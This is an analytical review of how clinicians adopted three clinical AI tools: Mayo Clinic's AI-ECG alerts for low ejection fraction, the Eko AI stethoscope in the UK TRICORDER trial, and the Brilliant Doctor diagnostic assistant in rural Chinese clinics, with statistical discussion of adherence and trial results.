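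High adopters were more often nurse practitioners or physician assistants than physicians, and more often worked in family medicine than in internal medicine. They also tended to have less complex patients. Age, gender, years of experience and number of patients made no significant difference, according to Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool*. High adopters did not order more scans than their colleagues after negative results, so they were not simply ordering more scans for every patient.

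The same press release describes high adopters as "less experienced in dealing with complex patients", which sounds like a lack of skill. Since years of experience made no difference, it is at least as likely that differences between their patients explain the pattern. A clinician can easily accept a suggested scan for a patient with one mild complaint, but has more reasons, some of them good, to decline it for a patient who has six diagnoses, a cardiologist and a recent echocardiogram.

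Luck must also have played a part, because each clinician received so few alerts. The 165 clinicians had 692 flagged patients over eight months, or about four each. If every clinician had exactly four alerts and a 50% chance of ordering a scan each time, about 31% would order three or four scans and count as high adopters, despite being no different from the rest. The actual share was 25%. The clinicians did differ, as the pattern of specialties and patients suggests, but four decisions are weak evidence of a clinician's attitude towards AI.

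### What clinicians found difficult

Barry and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction in Primary Care*, interviewed 29 clinicians from ten care teams in the alert group, the five with the highest adherence and the five with the lowest. Adherence was the share of alerts after which a team ordered the scan. Between December 2019 and February 2020, they held seven focus groups and five individual interviews. Neither the interviewers nor the clinicians knew how a team had scored, and the researchers who sorted the transcripts into themes found out only after they had finished. This is a strength, since an interviewer who knows that a team ignored its alerts may start looking for excuses.

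All the clinicians had received at least one positive result and could explain correctly what the tool did, so ignorance of its purpose does not explain why some scans were not done. Most saw some value in the tool, though a few thought it unnecessary. One was glad it had flagged a diagnosis that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The clinicians' most basic complaint was that the alerts came by email. Security problems, regulation and technical barriers had kept the alerts out of the record system, but the clinicians did not know that. One said that the message was "not linked to the chart", and they had to find the patient's record themselves. Some could not remember where in the record the report was, and they rarely opened it, although the researchers had spent four months refining it with clinicians. By the time the alerts arrived, clinicians remembered little of the training, and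 they said that they had no time to read the training packet. The reminders irritated them and made it harder to tell which alerts they had already dealt with.

The alerts also came at a bad time, between visits. With the patient in the room, clinicians could mention the result and order the scan immediately. Otherwise they had to phone the patient, which one clinician estimated would add half an hour to an already full day. It was also awkward to tell someone who felt well that a computer had found signs of possible heart failure. Some clinicians expected the patient to ask why the doctor had not noticed. They feared that the software would lower their standing with patients, unlike the Thai nurses, who had hoped it would improve theirs with physicians.

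Some alerts concerned patients for whom a scan made little sense. EAGLE excluded people with known heart failure but not those with other heart disease, so clinicians got alerts about patients they already knew had heart disease. One recalled that "after the first couple" of these, the natural response was to start disregarding the alerts. Another got an alert about a patient with end-stage liver failure. For someone in cancer treatment, a heart problem without symptoms might reasonably wait. Clinicians also wanted guidance on when to repeat a scan for patients who already had one on record, but found none.

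Cost was another concern. One clinician described telling a patient that their heart was normal, and then that the scan cost several thousand dollars. With a positive predictive value of around 30%, most patients scanned after an alert would be told their heart was normal. Some clinicians also worried that the extra scans would delay urgent ones. The trial gives little support to that worry, because scanning rose by only about one percentage point overall.

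Thao and colleagues later estimated that the programme costs $27,858 for each additional year of life in full health, well below the $100,000 threshold commonly used in American studies. But they calculated costs from the point of view of Medicare, the public insurer, so a doctor cannot use their estimate to tell what a patient would have to pay. Mayo Clinic and several of the authors hold patents on this kind of software and have licensed this algorithm to the company Anumana.

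### Results that nobody had requested

Deciding who was responsible for a result was harder than solving the problem with email. The software sent each result to the patient's primary care clinician, regardless of who had ordered the ECG or why. An emergency doctor might record an ECG on a Saturday night, and a family doctor who had not seen the patient for months would get an email about it on Monday.

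When a clinician orders a test, it is clear who has to deal with the result. But nobody had asked for the software's reading of the ECG, so it was unclear who should act on it. "We don't know whether we are supposed to follow up and do everything," one clinician told Barry and colleagues. When a patient was already in hospital under a cardiologist or on the way to surgery, the primary care clinician could ignore the alert or pass it on to a colleague who very probably knew already, and neither felt right. Clinicians could check the old ECGs and scans themselves, but that moved work from whoever had ordered the ECG to primary care.

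Thao and colleagues' figures suggest that the alerts did less for patients whose ECG came from a hospital ward or an emergency room. Among flagged outpatients, 49.2% had a scan with the alert and 30.5% without it, a difference of about 19 percentage points. The difference among all flagged patients was about 12 points, so it must have been smaller still for the hospital and emergency patients. Many of them would have had a scan anyway. Primary care clinicians who assumed that the hospital was handling the matter would often have been right, but they could not tell from the email when they were wrong.

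### Why high- and low-adherence teams described the same problems

Barry and colleagues found no prominent differences in themes between high-adherence and low-adherence teams. Clinicians in teams that usually ordered the scan also disliked the emails, the timing and the uncertainty about whose job it was. These obstacles therefore do not explain why some teams acted on the alerts and others did not.

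The simplest explanation is that every team faced the same obstacles. All ten belonged to one health system, with the same emails and the same routing rule. Such conditions can lower use across the whole system without causing differences between teams. If so, the obstacles help explain why the average was 50% rather than 80%, but not why teams varied around that average.

The real difference between the two sets of teams may also have been smaller than the difference in their scores. If EAGLE's 120 teams were split evenly, about 60 received alerts, roughly 12 each. Even if all 60 had the same 50% chance of ordering a scan after each alert, the top five would average about 75% and the bottom five about 25% by luck alone. The researchers also had to choose the teams before the trial's last alerts went out, so they probably had fewer than 12 alerts to judge each team by. Some of the "high-adherence"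 teams may have been average teams that scored high by chance.

Adherence also counts echocardiograms that the alert did not prompt. In the usual-care group, 38% of flagged patients had an echocardiogram, more than three-quarters of the rate in the alert group. A team could therefore have high adherence even if nobody on it read the emails, because its flagged patients were likely to get an echocardiogram anyway.

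The interviews also had limits. Of the 27 participants whose details are known, 17 came from high-adherence teams and only 10 from low-adherence teams. Themes record what people bring up, so two teams can raise the same problem even when it stops one of them twice as often as the other. Because the interviewers were blinded to adherence, they could not ask a team why it had ordered few scans. If patient complexity drives adoption, as Rushlow and colleagues' results suggest, clinicians might never mention it as a difference because they know only their own patients.

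Because there were so few alerts, luck and patient mix seem the most likely main reasons the teams responded differently, but the study cannot confirm this. The teams could also have differed in attitude or teamwork in ways that ten teams were too few to reveal.

### Justified refusal and neglect

An adherence score treats every missing scan alike. Not scanning the patient with end-stage liver failure was probably good medicine, but skipping a healthy 60-year-old's scan because the previous two alerts were useless is neglect, even if it is understandable. A less clear case is the clinician who skips the scan because they assume the cardiologist has seen the ECG, which is a sound decision if the cardiologist has and an oversight if not. The score can also mislead in the other direction, because a clinician who orders a pointless scan to stop the reminders counts as adherent.

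In the alert group, 349 flagged patients had no scan. If weak hearts (an ejection fraction of 40% or less) were as common among them as among the flagged patients who were scanned, somewhat fewer than 80 of them had a weak heart that nobody found. The true number could well be different, because clinicians did not choose at random whom to scan. The estimate also doesn't show how many of those patients would have benefited from knowing.

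Clinicians' reasons for not ordering a scan would help separate the two kinds of missing scan. EAGLE could collect these reasons, because its follow-up emails stopped only when the clinician ordered a scan or explained why not. But EAGLE's papers do not report how often clinicians overrode the software, and neither do the other studies that Naye and colleagues reviewed. Without a count of the reasons, a health service cannot tell whether to aim for 60% adherence or 90%. Pushing towards 100% would be a mistake, because it would mean scanning patients whom clinicians had been right not to scan.

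### A second trial, with the alert inside the record

A later trial (NCT05867407) addressed several of these complaints. Lopez-Jimenez, Alger and colleagues (2025), in *A multicenter pragmatic implementation study of AI-ECG-based clinical decision support software*, describe a plan to show the alert in the record system when a clinician opened the patient's chart, rather than send it by email. The alert would then usually come when the clinician was already thinking about that patient. It would also reach the person who was seeing the patient, which might ease the problem of responsibility.

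The researchers planned to recruit about 790 primary care and cardiology clinicians from five health systems and to cover more than 32,000 patient encounters. They planned to compare high and low adopters again, log how often clinicians accepted or dismissed the alerts, and survey them on why they had rejected or ignored a recommendation.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software* lists the trial as terminated, with 11,610 patients, a little over a third of the planned number of encounters. Syfrah, a website that republishes registry entries, dates the trial from June 2024 to 30 May 2025 and gives no results or reason for stopping. Lopez-Jimenez and colleagues had expected the main analysis in early 2026, but Mayo Clinic's page on the trial, *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of AI-ECG-Based Clinical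 Decision Support Software*, lists no publications. Anumana, which sells the software, sponsored the trial. Companies end trials for many reasons, including money and slow recruitment, so the termination is not evidence that the alerts failed. But because the trial ended early, nobody has shown whether moving the alerts into the record would have changed what clinicians did.

A trial in Taiwan offers some indirect evidence on who should receive such an alert. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a similar tool on hospital inpatients, whose doctors were already treating them. Among flagged patients, 13.0% were newly diagnosed with low ejection fraction when their doctors received alerts, compared with 8.9% when they did not. The alerts worked differently from those at Mayo.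 Doctors on the wards mainly responded by calling in a cardiologist, and the total number of scans did not rise.

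## AI stethoscopes in British general practices

British general practitioners (GPs, the doctors most National Health Service patients see first) got a result from the AI stethoscope only when they used it, whereas clinicians at Mayo Clinic received results without anyone requesting them. After a year, about 70% of the practices that had received the stethoscope were using it infrequently or not at all.

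The AI stethoscope's main purpose was to find heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. The symptoms, such as breathlessness, tiredness and swollen legs, have many other causes, and GPs often miss the disease. In the UK, 70% to 80% of new diagnoses come only after an emergency admission, although most of those patients had already been to their GP's practice. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) give that figure in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, the protocol for a trial testing whether the device would help GPs find these patients sooner.

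### A 15-second recording and the steps around it

The device is the Eko DUO, made by the Californian company Eko Health. It is about the size of a playing card and works as an ordinary stethoscope, but it also contains a microphone and electrodes. The clinician holds it against the upper left edge of the breastbone for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sounds and a single-lead ECG (one taken from a single angle). Three algorithms then each give a yes-or-no result, one for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, one for atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) and one for heart valve disease.

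The 15 seconds cover only the recording. An examination has more steps than that:

1. The clinician opens an app on their own smartphone, which connects to the stethoscope by Bluetooth.
2. They position the device and hold it there until the app has a clean recording.
3. The phone sends the recording to remote servers, where the algorithms run.
4. The clinician reads the results on the phone and types them into the patient's record.
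5. If the result for heart failure is positive, they order a blood test for natriuretic peptides, which rise when the heart is under strain. A raised level leads to an echocardiogram and a specialist's opinion.

These steps are not difficult, but they have to fit into a short appointment that the patient may have booked for something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, Pillay supposes, without having measured it, that the 15 seconds might bring two minutes of extra work, which would be a fifth of a ten-minute appointment. The last step is also slow. According to the protocol, only 10% of patients referred for suspected heart failure complete the tests to time and target, so a GP who acts on a positive result may wait a long time to learn whether it was right.

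The researchers, most of them at Imperial College London, excluded practices with poor Wi-Fi or mobile data in the consulting rooms, which spared GPs the slow uploads that Thai nurses had struggled with. They planned to put a stethoscope in each consulting room, pair every clinician's phone with every stethoscope in the practice and leave instructions beside each one. Clinicians got one in-person training session. After that, they could choose whether to use the device and on which patients. Kelshiker and colleagues acknowledged in the protocol that setting no expectation of use might limit how long practices kept using the stethoscopes, but they wanted to disturb the GPs' ordinary work as little as possible.

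### The TRICORDER trial

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) published the results in the *Lancet* under the same main title. Between October 2023 and May 2024 they randomly assigned 205 practices, 96 to receive the stethoscopes and 109 to carry on as usual. The 96 practices had 701,933 registered patients and the other 109 had 851,242. The main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the health service's records over 12 months. It covered all registered patients, whether or not anyone had examined them with the device.

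In the intention-to-treat analysis, practices with the stethoscope recorded new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without it. The data were reasonably compatible with ratios from 0.86 to 1.02 (the 95% interval), so the trial found no increase. Diagnoses also did not shift from hospitals to the community, which was the other main hope. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not increase significantly either.

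The raw counts look slightly worse for the device. Medcalf's Imperial College news article, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, gives 1,342 new cases in the practices with stethoscopes and 1,984 in the others. The rates are 1.9 and 2.3 per 1,000 registered patients, a ratio of 0.82. The published ratio of 0.94 presumably allows for differences between the practices. Neither figure shows that the stethoscope made GPs worse at finding heart failure, since an interval that reaches 1.02 is compatible with no effect.

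### How much practices used it

During the trial, 972 clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations with the device, about 13 each or roughly one a month. If every examination was of a different patient, they used it on 1.8% of the patients registered with their practices.

It is hard to say how large that share should have been, because a GP has no reason to listen to the heart of someone with a rash, and the trial had no list of patients who ought to have had the examination. At Mayo, by contrast, the alert identified the patient and the recommended scan, so the researchers could count the scans that nobody ordered. The stethoscope trial's protocol let clinicians examine anyone they thought appropriate, with or without symptoms of heart failure, although Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) describes the 12,725 as patients with such symptoms.

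Practices averaged 133 examinations a year, more than twice the minimum of 60 that the researchers had assumed in their protocol. Kelshiker and colleagues had also planned to check use at six months. If practices were averaging fewer than five recordings a month, they would consider repeat training, moving stethoscopes to other practices, linking the device to the record system or other remedies. The practices probably passed that check comfortably, since they averaged 11 a month over the whole year and use was higher earlier in the year.

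Use varied widely between practices, which the average hides. According to Pillay, five practices made 34% of all the recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth of the total. If examinations followed the same pattern, those five practices averaged about 865 in the year and the other 91 averaged about 92. The busiest practice would have done around 2,400, or nearly ten every working day, which looks more like a routine check of all patients than a response to suspected heart disease. A median, or a count of practices that had largely stopped using the stethoscope, would have given a better warning of low use than the average.

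Pillay also reports that nearly 40% of practices had stopped using the stethoscope by the twelfth month. Together with the widely reported 70%, this suggests that about 38 of the 96 practices had stopped, 29 used it infrequently, and 29 still used it regularly. These numbers are approximate because Pillay's article is a second-hand account and contains at least one error, discussed below.

### Why clinicians put it down

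When the researchers asked clinicians what had hindered the device's use, the most common complaint, according to Pillay, was that it did not fit the way they already worked. It had no link to the electronic record, so clinicians had to enter the results by hand, and getting a clean signal was sometimes frustrating. Kelshiker told Imperial College that use declined in some practices because the device "added extra steps to routine care" and connected poorly with the records.

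When the researchers asked what would most improve uptake, clinicians ranked a link to the record system above financial incentives. This is informative because GPs had an obvious reason to ask for money. But a survey records only what people believe would change their behaviour. The Mayo clinicians had also wanted their alerts in the record, and nobody has yet shown that alerts work better there.

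The Mayo trial sent its alerts by email, and about half of the flagged patients had no scan. Pillay, who cites the trial as proof that integration works, wrongly describes an automatic alert in the record with "near-complete uptake". The more relevant difference between the trials is probably that Mayo's software produced its results without anyone having to open an app.

Some GPs may have had sound medical reasons for not using the device. In the essay *Chest auscultation*, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), two retired professors and a former professor of general practice, point out that doctors often listen to a chest as a quick check when serious disease is unlikely and would remain unlikely even after an abnormal finding. In such cases, they write, comparing one's own normal finding with an algorithm's could be "disturbing and a waste of time". They add that a smart stethoscope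 must still be placed correctly and still picks up noise from the room and from rubbing against the skin, and they think doctors take pride in what they can hear for themselves. The essay is not based on interviews with the trial's GPs, so these are only possible motives.

Use of other optional devices has been similarly mixed. A 2026 review, *Implementation of C-Reactive Protein Point-of-Care Testing for Respiratory Tract Infections*, covers a finger-prick blood test that helps GPs decide whether a cough needs antibiotics. In three of the 16 studies that reported use, clinicians ran the test in less than 6% of eligible consultations. In the other 13, the figure ranged from 26% to 98%. Some clinicians said they used the test only when unsure of the diagnosis, which is sensible but would look like low adoption in a usage log.

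As at Mayo, obstacles that everyone shared can explain why use was low overall, but not why one practice made thousands of recordings while dozens gave up. One enthusiastic nurse or a regular clinic for older patients could explain the difference, but Pillay does not say what the busiest practice did differently. The protocol allowed for interviews with high and low users if the six-month check went badly. Average use was high enough to pass, but the interviews would still have been useful.

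### Patients who had the examination

The trial's more encouraging result comes from comparing patients examined with the stethoscope with similar patients in the control practices, rather than comparing all the practices that had the stethoscope with all those that did not. Thomas Lumley, a professor of biostatistics at the University of Auckland, quotes the results from the *Lancet* abstract in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026).

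| New diagnosis | Rate in examined patients relative to matched controls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
| Valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

These figures reached the public first, when the researchers presented them at a cardiology congress in Madrid in 2025 and news outlets led with them. For example, Galvin (2025), in *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds*, reported that patients examined with the stethoscope were more than twice as likely to get a heart failure diagnosis. Galvin also described the 1.5 million people registered with the practices as patients with symptoms of heart failure, though most had no such symptoms. The intention-to-treat result followed in the *Lancet* in January 2026. Lumley points out that the trial had already finished by the time of the congress,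 and that only the analysis was different.

The manufacturer's announcement, Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), again opened with the results for the examined patients. Eko had an obvious commercial reason to prefer those figures. According to the protocol, however, public and charitable funders paid for the trial, and Eko had no part in designing it or analysing the data.

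### How much low use could hide

The researchers explain the two results by saying that the stethoscope works but too few patients were examined with it to affect the total. Some arithmetic shows how far this can be true.

Suppose that each of the 12,725 examinations was of a different patient, that the device had no effect on anyone else, and that a full year of diagnoses followed each examination. Suppose too that about 2 in every 1,000 registered patients normally get a new heart failure diagnosis in a year, which is close to the rate across both groups. If the examined patients had only average risk, about 25 of them would have been diagnosed anyway. Multiplying that by 2.33 gives 59 diagnoses, or 34 extra. About 1,404 diagnoses would have been expected across all 96 practices, so 34 more is a rise of 2.4%. The trial could not reliably detect a rise that small, because its interval is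 16 percentage points wide.

Kelshiker and colleagues designed the trial to detect a much larger effect, a 22% increase in diagnoses (though the rates in their protocol, 0.62 and 0.79 per 1,000, differ by 27%). If the 1.8% of patients who were examined had been at average risk, the device would have had to multiply their diagnoses by about 13 to raise the total by 22%. The researchers had planned for even less use, since 60 examinations in an average British practice of 8,500 patients would reach only 0.7% of them. So even if use had gone to plan, the trial would have had little chance of showing a benefit across whole practices.

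But patients who have their hearts examined are probably at higher risk than average. GPs usually listen to a heart for a reason, and in this trial the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease, as Florian Klinglmueller notes in a comment on StatsChat, quoting the *Lancet* paper. The higher their initial risk, the more diagnoses the same ratio adds to the total. The next table repeats the calculation for three levels of risk, using both the reported ratio of 2.33 and the bottom of its interval, 1.28.

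| Risk of examined patients before any effect of the device | Rise in practice-wide diagnoses if the true ratio is 1.28 | Rise if it is 2.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the average registered patient | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Three times the average | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Five times the average | 2.5% | 12.1% |

The randomised comparison puts the largest plausible rise at about 2%, well below 7% or 12%. So if the examined patients had three to five times the average risk, the device probably did not multiply their diagnoses by 2.33, though a ratio nearer 1.28 would fit. A ratio of 2.33 would just about fit if the examined patients had average risk, which is possible if the busiest practices were examining nearly everybody. Low use can therefore hide a modest benefit, but it is a less convincing explanation for why a large one would not show up.

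These calculations are rough. Some patients were examined late in the year, which left less time for a diagnosis, and any repeat examinations would mean fewer people could have benefited. Both would make the expected rises smaller. The three levels of risk are also assumptions, since the true risk depends on whom each GP chose to examine.

### The dispute over the comparison

Lumley objects that the comparison of examined patients is no longer randomised. The trial assigned practices at random, but the GPs decided whom to examine. Control patients needed only to have had at least one face-to-face consultation, whether or not anyone had listened to their hearts. The researchers also lacked the information to link all the examined patients to their records, so the analysis covers only about half of them.

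According to Pillay, the researchers used propensity scores to make the groups comparable. A propensity score is an estimate of how likely a patient was to have the examination, given their age, illnesses and other details in the record. The researchers matched each examined patient with a control patient who had a similar score.

This accounts for differences that are in the records, but much less for what the GP could see. Two 70-year-olds with high blood pressure may have nearly identical records, even if one comes in out of breath and the other with a sore knee. The GP is far more likely to use a stethoscope on the breathless patient, who is also far more likely to have heart failure. That patient would probably be diagnosed sooner with any stethoscope, or none. Examined patients were diagnosed sooner in the trial, but that finding has the same weakness.

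The researchers have a reasonable case too. Because 98% of patients never had the examination, an intention-to-treat analysis can reveal little about its effects, and studying them requires looking at the patients who had it. Among these patients, detection was higher for all three conditions that the algorithms screen for, and none of the three confidence intervals includes 1. The mechanism is also believable, most of all for atrial fibrillation, because an ECG shows the rhythm directly. As Lumley points out, a doctor can often notice atrial fibrillation by taking a pulse, but the doctor may not take one. Kelshiker and colleagues also worded their claim carefully in the *Lancet*, writing that use of the device was "independently associated" with higher detection.

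Bächtiger went further in comments to the press, telling Imperial College that such tools can support earlier detection "but only if they are used and properly integrated" into clinical work. Bächtiger thus treated the benefit as established and getting GPs to use the device as the only remaining problem. Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation, who commented on the trial for Hinze, took a similar view and suggested reserving the stethoscope for patients at higher risk.

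Lumley's objection is the stronger argument about the size of the effect. Unrecorded symptoms would raise all three ratios together, so their agreement is weak evidence, and a heart failure ratio of 2.33 is hard to reconcile with the randomised result unless GPs were examining people at ordinary risk. The device may well have found some patients whom GPs would have missed, but how many is unknown. A trial that randomly assigned individual patients with symptoms to an AI examination or an ordinary one would be a much better way to find out. Lumley still credits the researchers and the *Lancet* for putting the randomised analysis first in the paper.

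### False positives and missed cases

Digital Health reported that about two-thirds of the patients whom the stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it when checked with a blood test or scan. The positive predictive value was therefore around a third, similar to that of the Mayo software. A false positive has milder consequences in one respect, because a British GP follows up with a blood test rather than an expensive scan, but the patient still wonders about heart failure until the result comes back.

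One correct flag in three is about what one would expect from a fairly accurate test for an uncommon disease. Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues had tested the heart failure algorithm in London before the trial (*Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, 2022). Imperial College London's *Artificial Intelligence tool could help GPs diagnose heart failure* gives its sensitivity as 91% and its specificity as 80%. With those figures, one flag in three is correct if about 10% of the people examined have a weak heart. If only 2% do, as might happen in routine checks, about one in twelve is correct. This supports the researchers' advice to use the stethoscope only on patients with symptoms of heart disease.

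The algorithm may also have missed many patients in ordinary use. In the same comment on StatsChat, Klinglmueller says that the *Lancet* paper puts the device's sensitivity at only 20% to 40%, with a specificity above 90%, and that it was hard to find how the researchers had established who was really ill. Sensitivity may have dropped from 91% partly because the algorithm looks for a low ejection fraction, whereas the trial's main outcome included every type of heart failure, some of which leave the ejection fraction normal. GPs' recordings may also have been poorer than those in the earlier study. A test that misses more than half of cases cannot rule the disease out, and a GP reassured by a negative result might delay a blood test that the symptoms alone would have justified.

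Results from trained users are of limited help in understanding how GPs use AI stethoscopes. Hinze describes a study in which an AI stethoscope detected valve disease with a sensitivity of 92.3%, against 46.2% for an ordinary stethoscope. But only 13 patients had the disease, so the AI stethoscope detected 12 cases and the ordinary one 6. Specially trained study coordinators operated the AI device, rather than GPs during consultations, and several of the study's authors were current or former employees of the manufacturer.

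In September 2025, four months before the *Lancet* published the randomised result, Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reported that practices in Wales, South London and Sussex were due to receive the stethoscope. It added that a wider rollout would need more work on fitting the device into GPs' routines.

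## A diagnostic assistant in six rural Chinese clinics

Doctors in Pinggu, a rural county near Beijing, seldom used their diagnostic assistant, Brilliant Doctor, to reach a diagnosis, even though it was linked to the patient's record. It opened beside the record whenever they opened a patient's file, and it based its suggestions on whatever they typed there. Clinicians at Mayo Clinic wanted a similar setup, with alerts inside the record, and British GPs thought a link to the record would raise use more than money would.

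In early 2019, the software was installed in all 18 of Pinggu's first-tier clinics, the lowest of three levels in the Chinese health system. These clinics and two larger hospitals serve more than 400,000 people. Rural residents have to visit their local clinic before a bigger hospital will see them, so the clinics get many patients they cannot treat.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China*, studied six of the clinics that summer, about six months after the software arrived. They observed for ten days, four to six hours a day, and interviewed 22 clinicians: 11 physicians, 7 surgeons and 4 doctors of traditional Chinese medicine. The researchers had no ties to the software's maker or to the government agency that chose it. They had read about the software in the news and approached the clinics themselves, so they had less reason to judge it leniently than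 Google's staff had in Thailand.

They had asked all 18 clinics, however, and 12 did not take part. The heads of the other six helped to recruit the interviewees. Clinics unhappy with the software may have been less willing to admit researchers, in which case the study overstates the software's popularity. Wang and colleagues also pooled their findings from the six clinics, so readers cannot tell whether one used the software more than another. Their study is informative instead about variation between types of doctor and types of patient.

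### What the software offered

Brilliant Doctor filled about a third of the screen. It listed possible diagnoses at the top, each with a confidence score, and updated them as the doctor typed. In one example, the first suggestion was a heart attack, at 54.44%, and the second was gastritis, at 2.69%. Below the diagnoses, it suggested tests, treatments and medicines. It also warned about risky prescriptions and offered a collection of similar cases from leading hospitals and a search engine for drugs and diseases. The search engine was useful because the clinics kept these computers off the internet for security.

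Doctors could give the software information in two ways. They could write their notes in the record as usual, and the software would pick out the symptoms. Or they could click through about 50 screening questions, page by page, on symptoms, medical history, diet and mood. After they chose one of the suggested diagnoses, the software wrote the text of the record for them. The designers intended this second method to save work.

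### The same consultation in two versions

Suppose a patient comes in with a new stomach pain. The table follows the visit through the six steps that Wang and colleagues identified.

| Step | What the designers had in mind | What happened in the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hear the complaint | The patient describes the pain and the doctor listens | The doctor asks and types at once, while other patients in the room interrupt |
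| 2. Record the symptoms | The doctor clicks through the screening questions | The doctor types the main symptoms and skips much of the history |
| 3. Make a diagnosis | The doctor considers the software's suggestions | The doctor has decided by the time the symptoms are typed |
| 4. Record the diagnosis | The doctor picks a suggestion and the software fills in the text | The doctor simply keeps typing |
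| 5. Choose tests and treatment | The doctor considers the suggested tests and drugs | The doctor stops typing and discusses the options with the patient |
| 6. Record the plan | The doctor clicks on a suggested treatment | The doctor types it |
| Total time | At least 10 minutes | 2 to 4 minutes |

In the second version, doctors have no pause between steps 2 and 4 to read the suggestions. The only real pause comes at step 5, when doctor and patient talk about treatment. Cost mattered a great deal in that conversation because many of the patients were poor, but the software had no information about their income or insurance.

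The clinicians accepted that the longer version was more rigorous, but they had no time for it. One said each doctor usually saw 75 patients a day. At 10 minutes each, they would take twelve and a half hours, compared with less than four hours at 3 minutes each. Another said two doctors shared about 150 patients a day towards the end of the year, when the clinics were busiest. That is also 75 each, so the figure may describe a busy day better than an average one. But even 40 patients at 10 minutes each would take more than six and a half hours.

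The clinics were also short of nurses, who would normally take the patient's temperature, blood pressure and history beforehand. The doctors called the detailed questions "nice to have" and mostly skipped them. With so little information, the software made less accurate suggestions, which gave doctors even less reason to type in more. Wang and colleagues also mention that some patients came with another person's insurance card to get better cover. They do not connect this with the software, but it could mean that part of the history in a patient's record was someone else's.

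### Typing, templates and handwritten lists

When doctors used the diagnostic suggestions at all, they got them by typing into the record instead of answering the screening questions. The designers had allowed for both methods but expected the questions to be easier. One physician had tried the questions a couple of times and then given up. Some, such as the one about the patient's marital status, seemed irrelevant, but the physician had to tick "Not applicable" to reach the next page. The physician also disliked having to follow the software's line of reasoning and said that it seemed "designed to replace doctors".

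Clinicians said about 80% of patients came to renew a prescription for a long-term illness or to get a hospital referral. A patient with known high blood pressure who needs more tablets doesn't need a new diagnosis, but the clinic still has to complete the record. For refills, doctors therefore skipped the software, which would have asked for the patient's medical history again, and edited their own templates in the record system.

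If the 80% figure is right, only about 15 of a doctor's 75 daily patients had a new problem that the clinic could treat itself. A doctor who spent 10 minutes on each of those and 2 minutes on each of the other 60 would need four and a half hours, which fits into a working day. The number of patients therefore explains why nobody clicked through the questions for everyone, but not fully why doctors rarely did so for those 15. The people waiting in the room must have been part of the reason, since they could see how long the doctor was taking. Many of the suggestions were also of little use in these clinics.

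On a small monitor, the assistant's window could hide the "Save" or "Exit" button, so doctors minimised it or pushed it aside. Minimising it presumably hid the warnings as well. Doctors who kept it open had to scroll to find the warnings, and they did not read them when there were many. The software gave its support automatically, as the Mayo alerts did, but doctors could dismiss the window before reading anything in it.

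The fourth habit, which was older than the software, was keeping handwritten lists of the medicines doctors could prescribe that the pharmacy had in stock. Doctors updated the lists every week. If they prescribed something that had run out, the pharmacy phoned, and they changed the prescription and then the list. Brilliant Doctor was not connected to the pharmacy's system, so it could not replace the lists.

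The software did replace other notes. Before it came, one doctor had kept a spreadsheet of drug information to consult during visits, and another had made a table of medicines that should not be combined and pasted it on the wall. Both now used the software instead. It could replace these notes because drug interactions are the same in every clinic, whereas pharmacy stock differs between clinics and from week to week.

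### Advice the clinics could not follow

The clinics could do basic blood and urine tests and record an ECG, but none of the six had a CT scanner. A surgeon described an older patient with a history of bronchitis who had recently had flu and was now short of breath. The cause might have been pneumonia or emphysema (lasting damage to the air sacs of the lungs), and the patient needed a CT scan to show which it was. The software could suggest the scan, but the surgeon already knew the patient needed one and would have to go to a hospital for it.

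Medicines were a similar problem, because health policy barred the clinics from stocking certain drugs. Policy also restricted what doctors could record. A doctor who suspected hypertension, for instance, could record only that the patient had high blood pressure and needed further examination. A doctor who clicked on "hypertension" in the list of suggestions would have had to delete the text that the software added to the record.

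Insurance made it riskier to follow the software. Patients paid part of the fee in advance, and the clinic claimed the rest from the insurer later. The insurer could refuse the claim if a diagnosis or prescription looked improper, for example because it included too many antibiotics, and the doctor responsible had to pay out of their own pocket. Wang and colleagues do not report that anyone lost money by accepting a suggestion, but doctors who could be charged for an unusual prescription had good reason to stick to familiar ones.

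The clinicians also worried about another kind of blame. One physician said patients regarded their doctor as a friend and would forgive a medicine that did not work, but would complain if a machine had recommended it. The physician did not know who would then be responsible.

Wang and colleagues believe that a more accurate algorithm would not have changed their findings. This is convincing for the crowded rooms, the missing scanner and the insurance rules, but less so for the doctors' complaints about the suggestions themselves. The doctors found the list of possible diagnoses "generally good", but said that the first one was not always right and that the confidence scores could be as low as 30%. The study did not test the software's accuracy, so it is unclear how much better it could have been.

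### Who found a use for it

Surgeons got little from Brilliant Doctor because its designers built it mainly for internal medicine, and it hardly covered wounds and fractures. One surgeon recalled that it had last been useful for a patient with abdominal pain, which was not really a surgical problem. The software was even less useful to doctors of traditional Chinese medicine, because it had no codes for their diagnoses, recommended none of their medicines, and could not take account of what they learned from feeling a patient's pulse. These two groups made up half of the interviewees.

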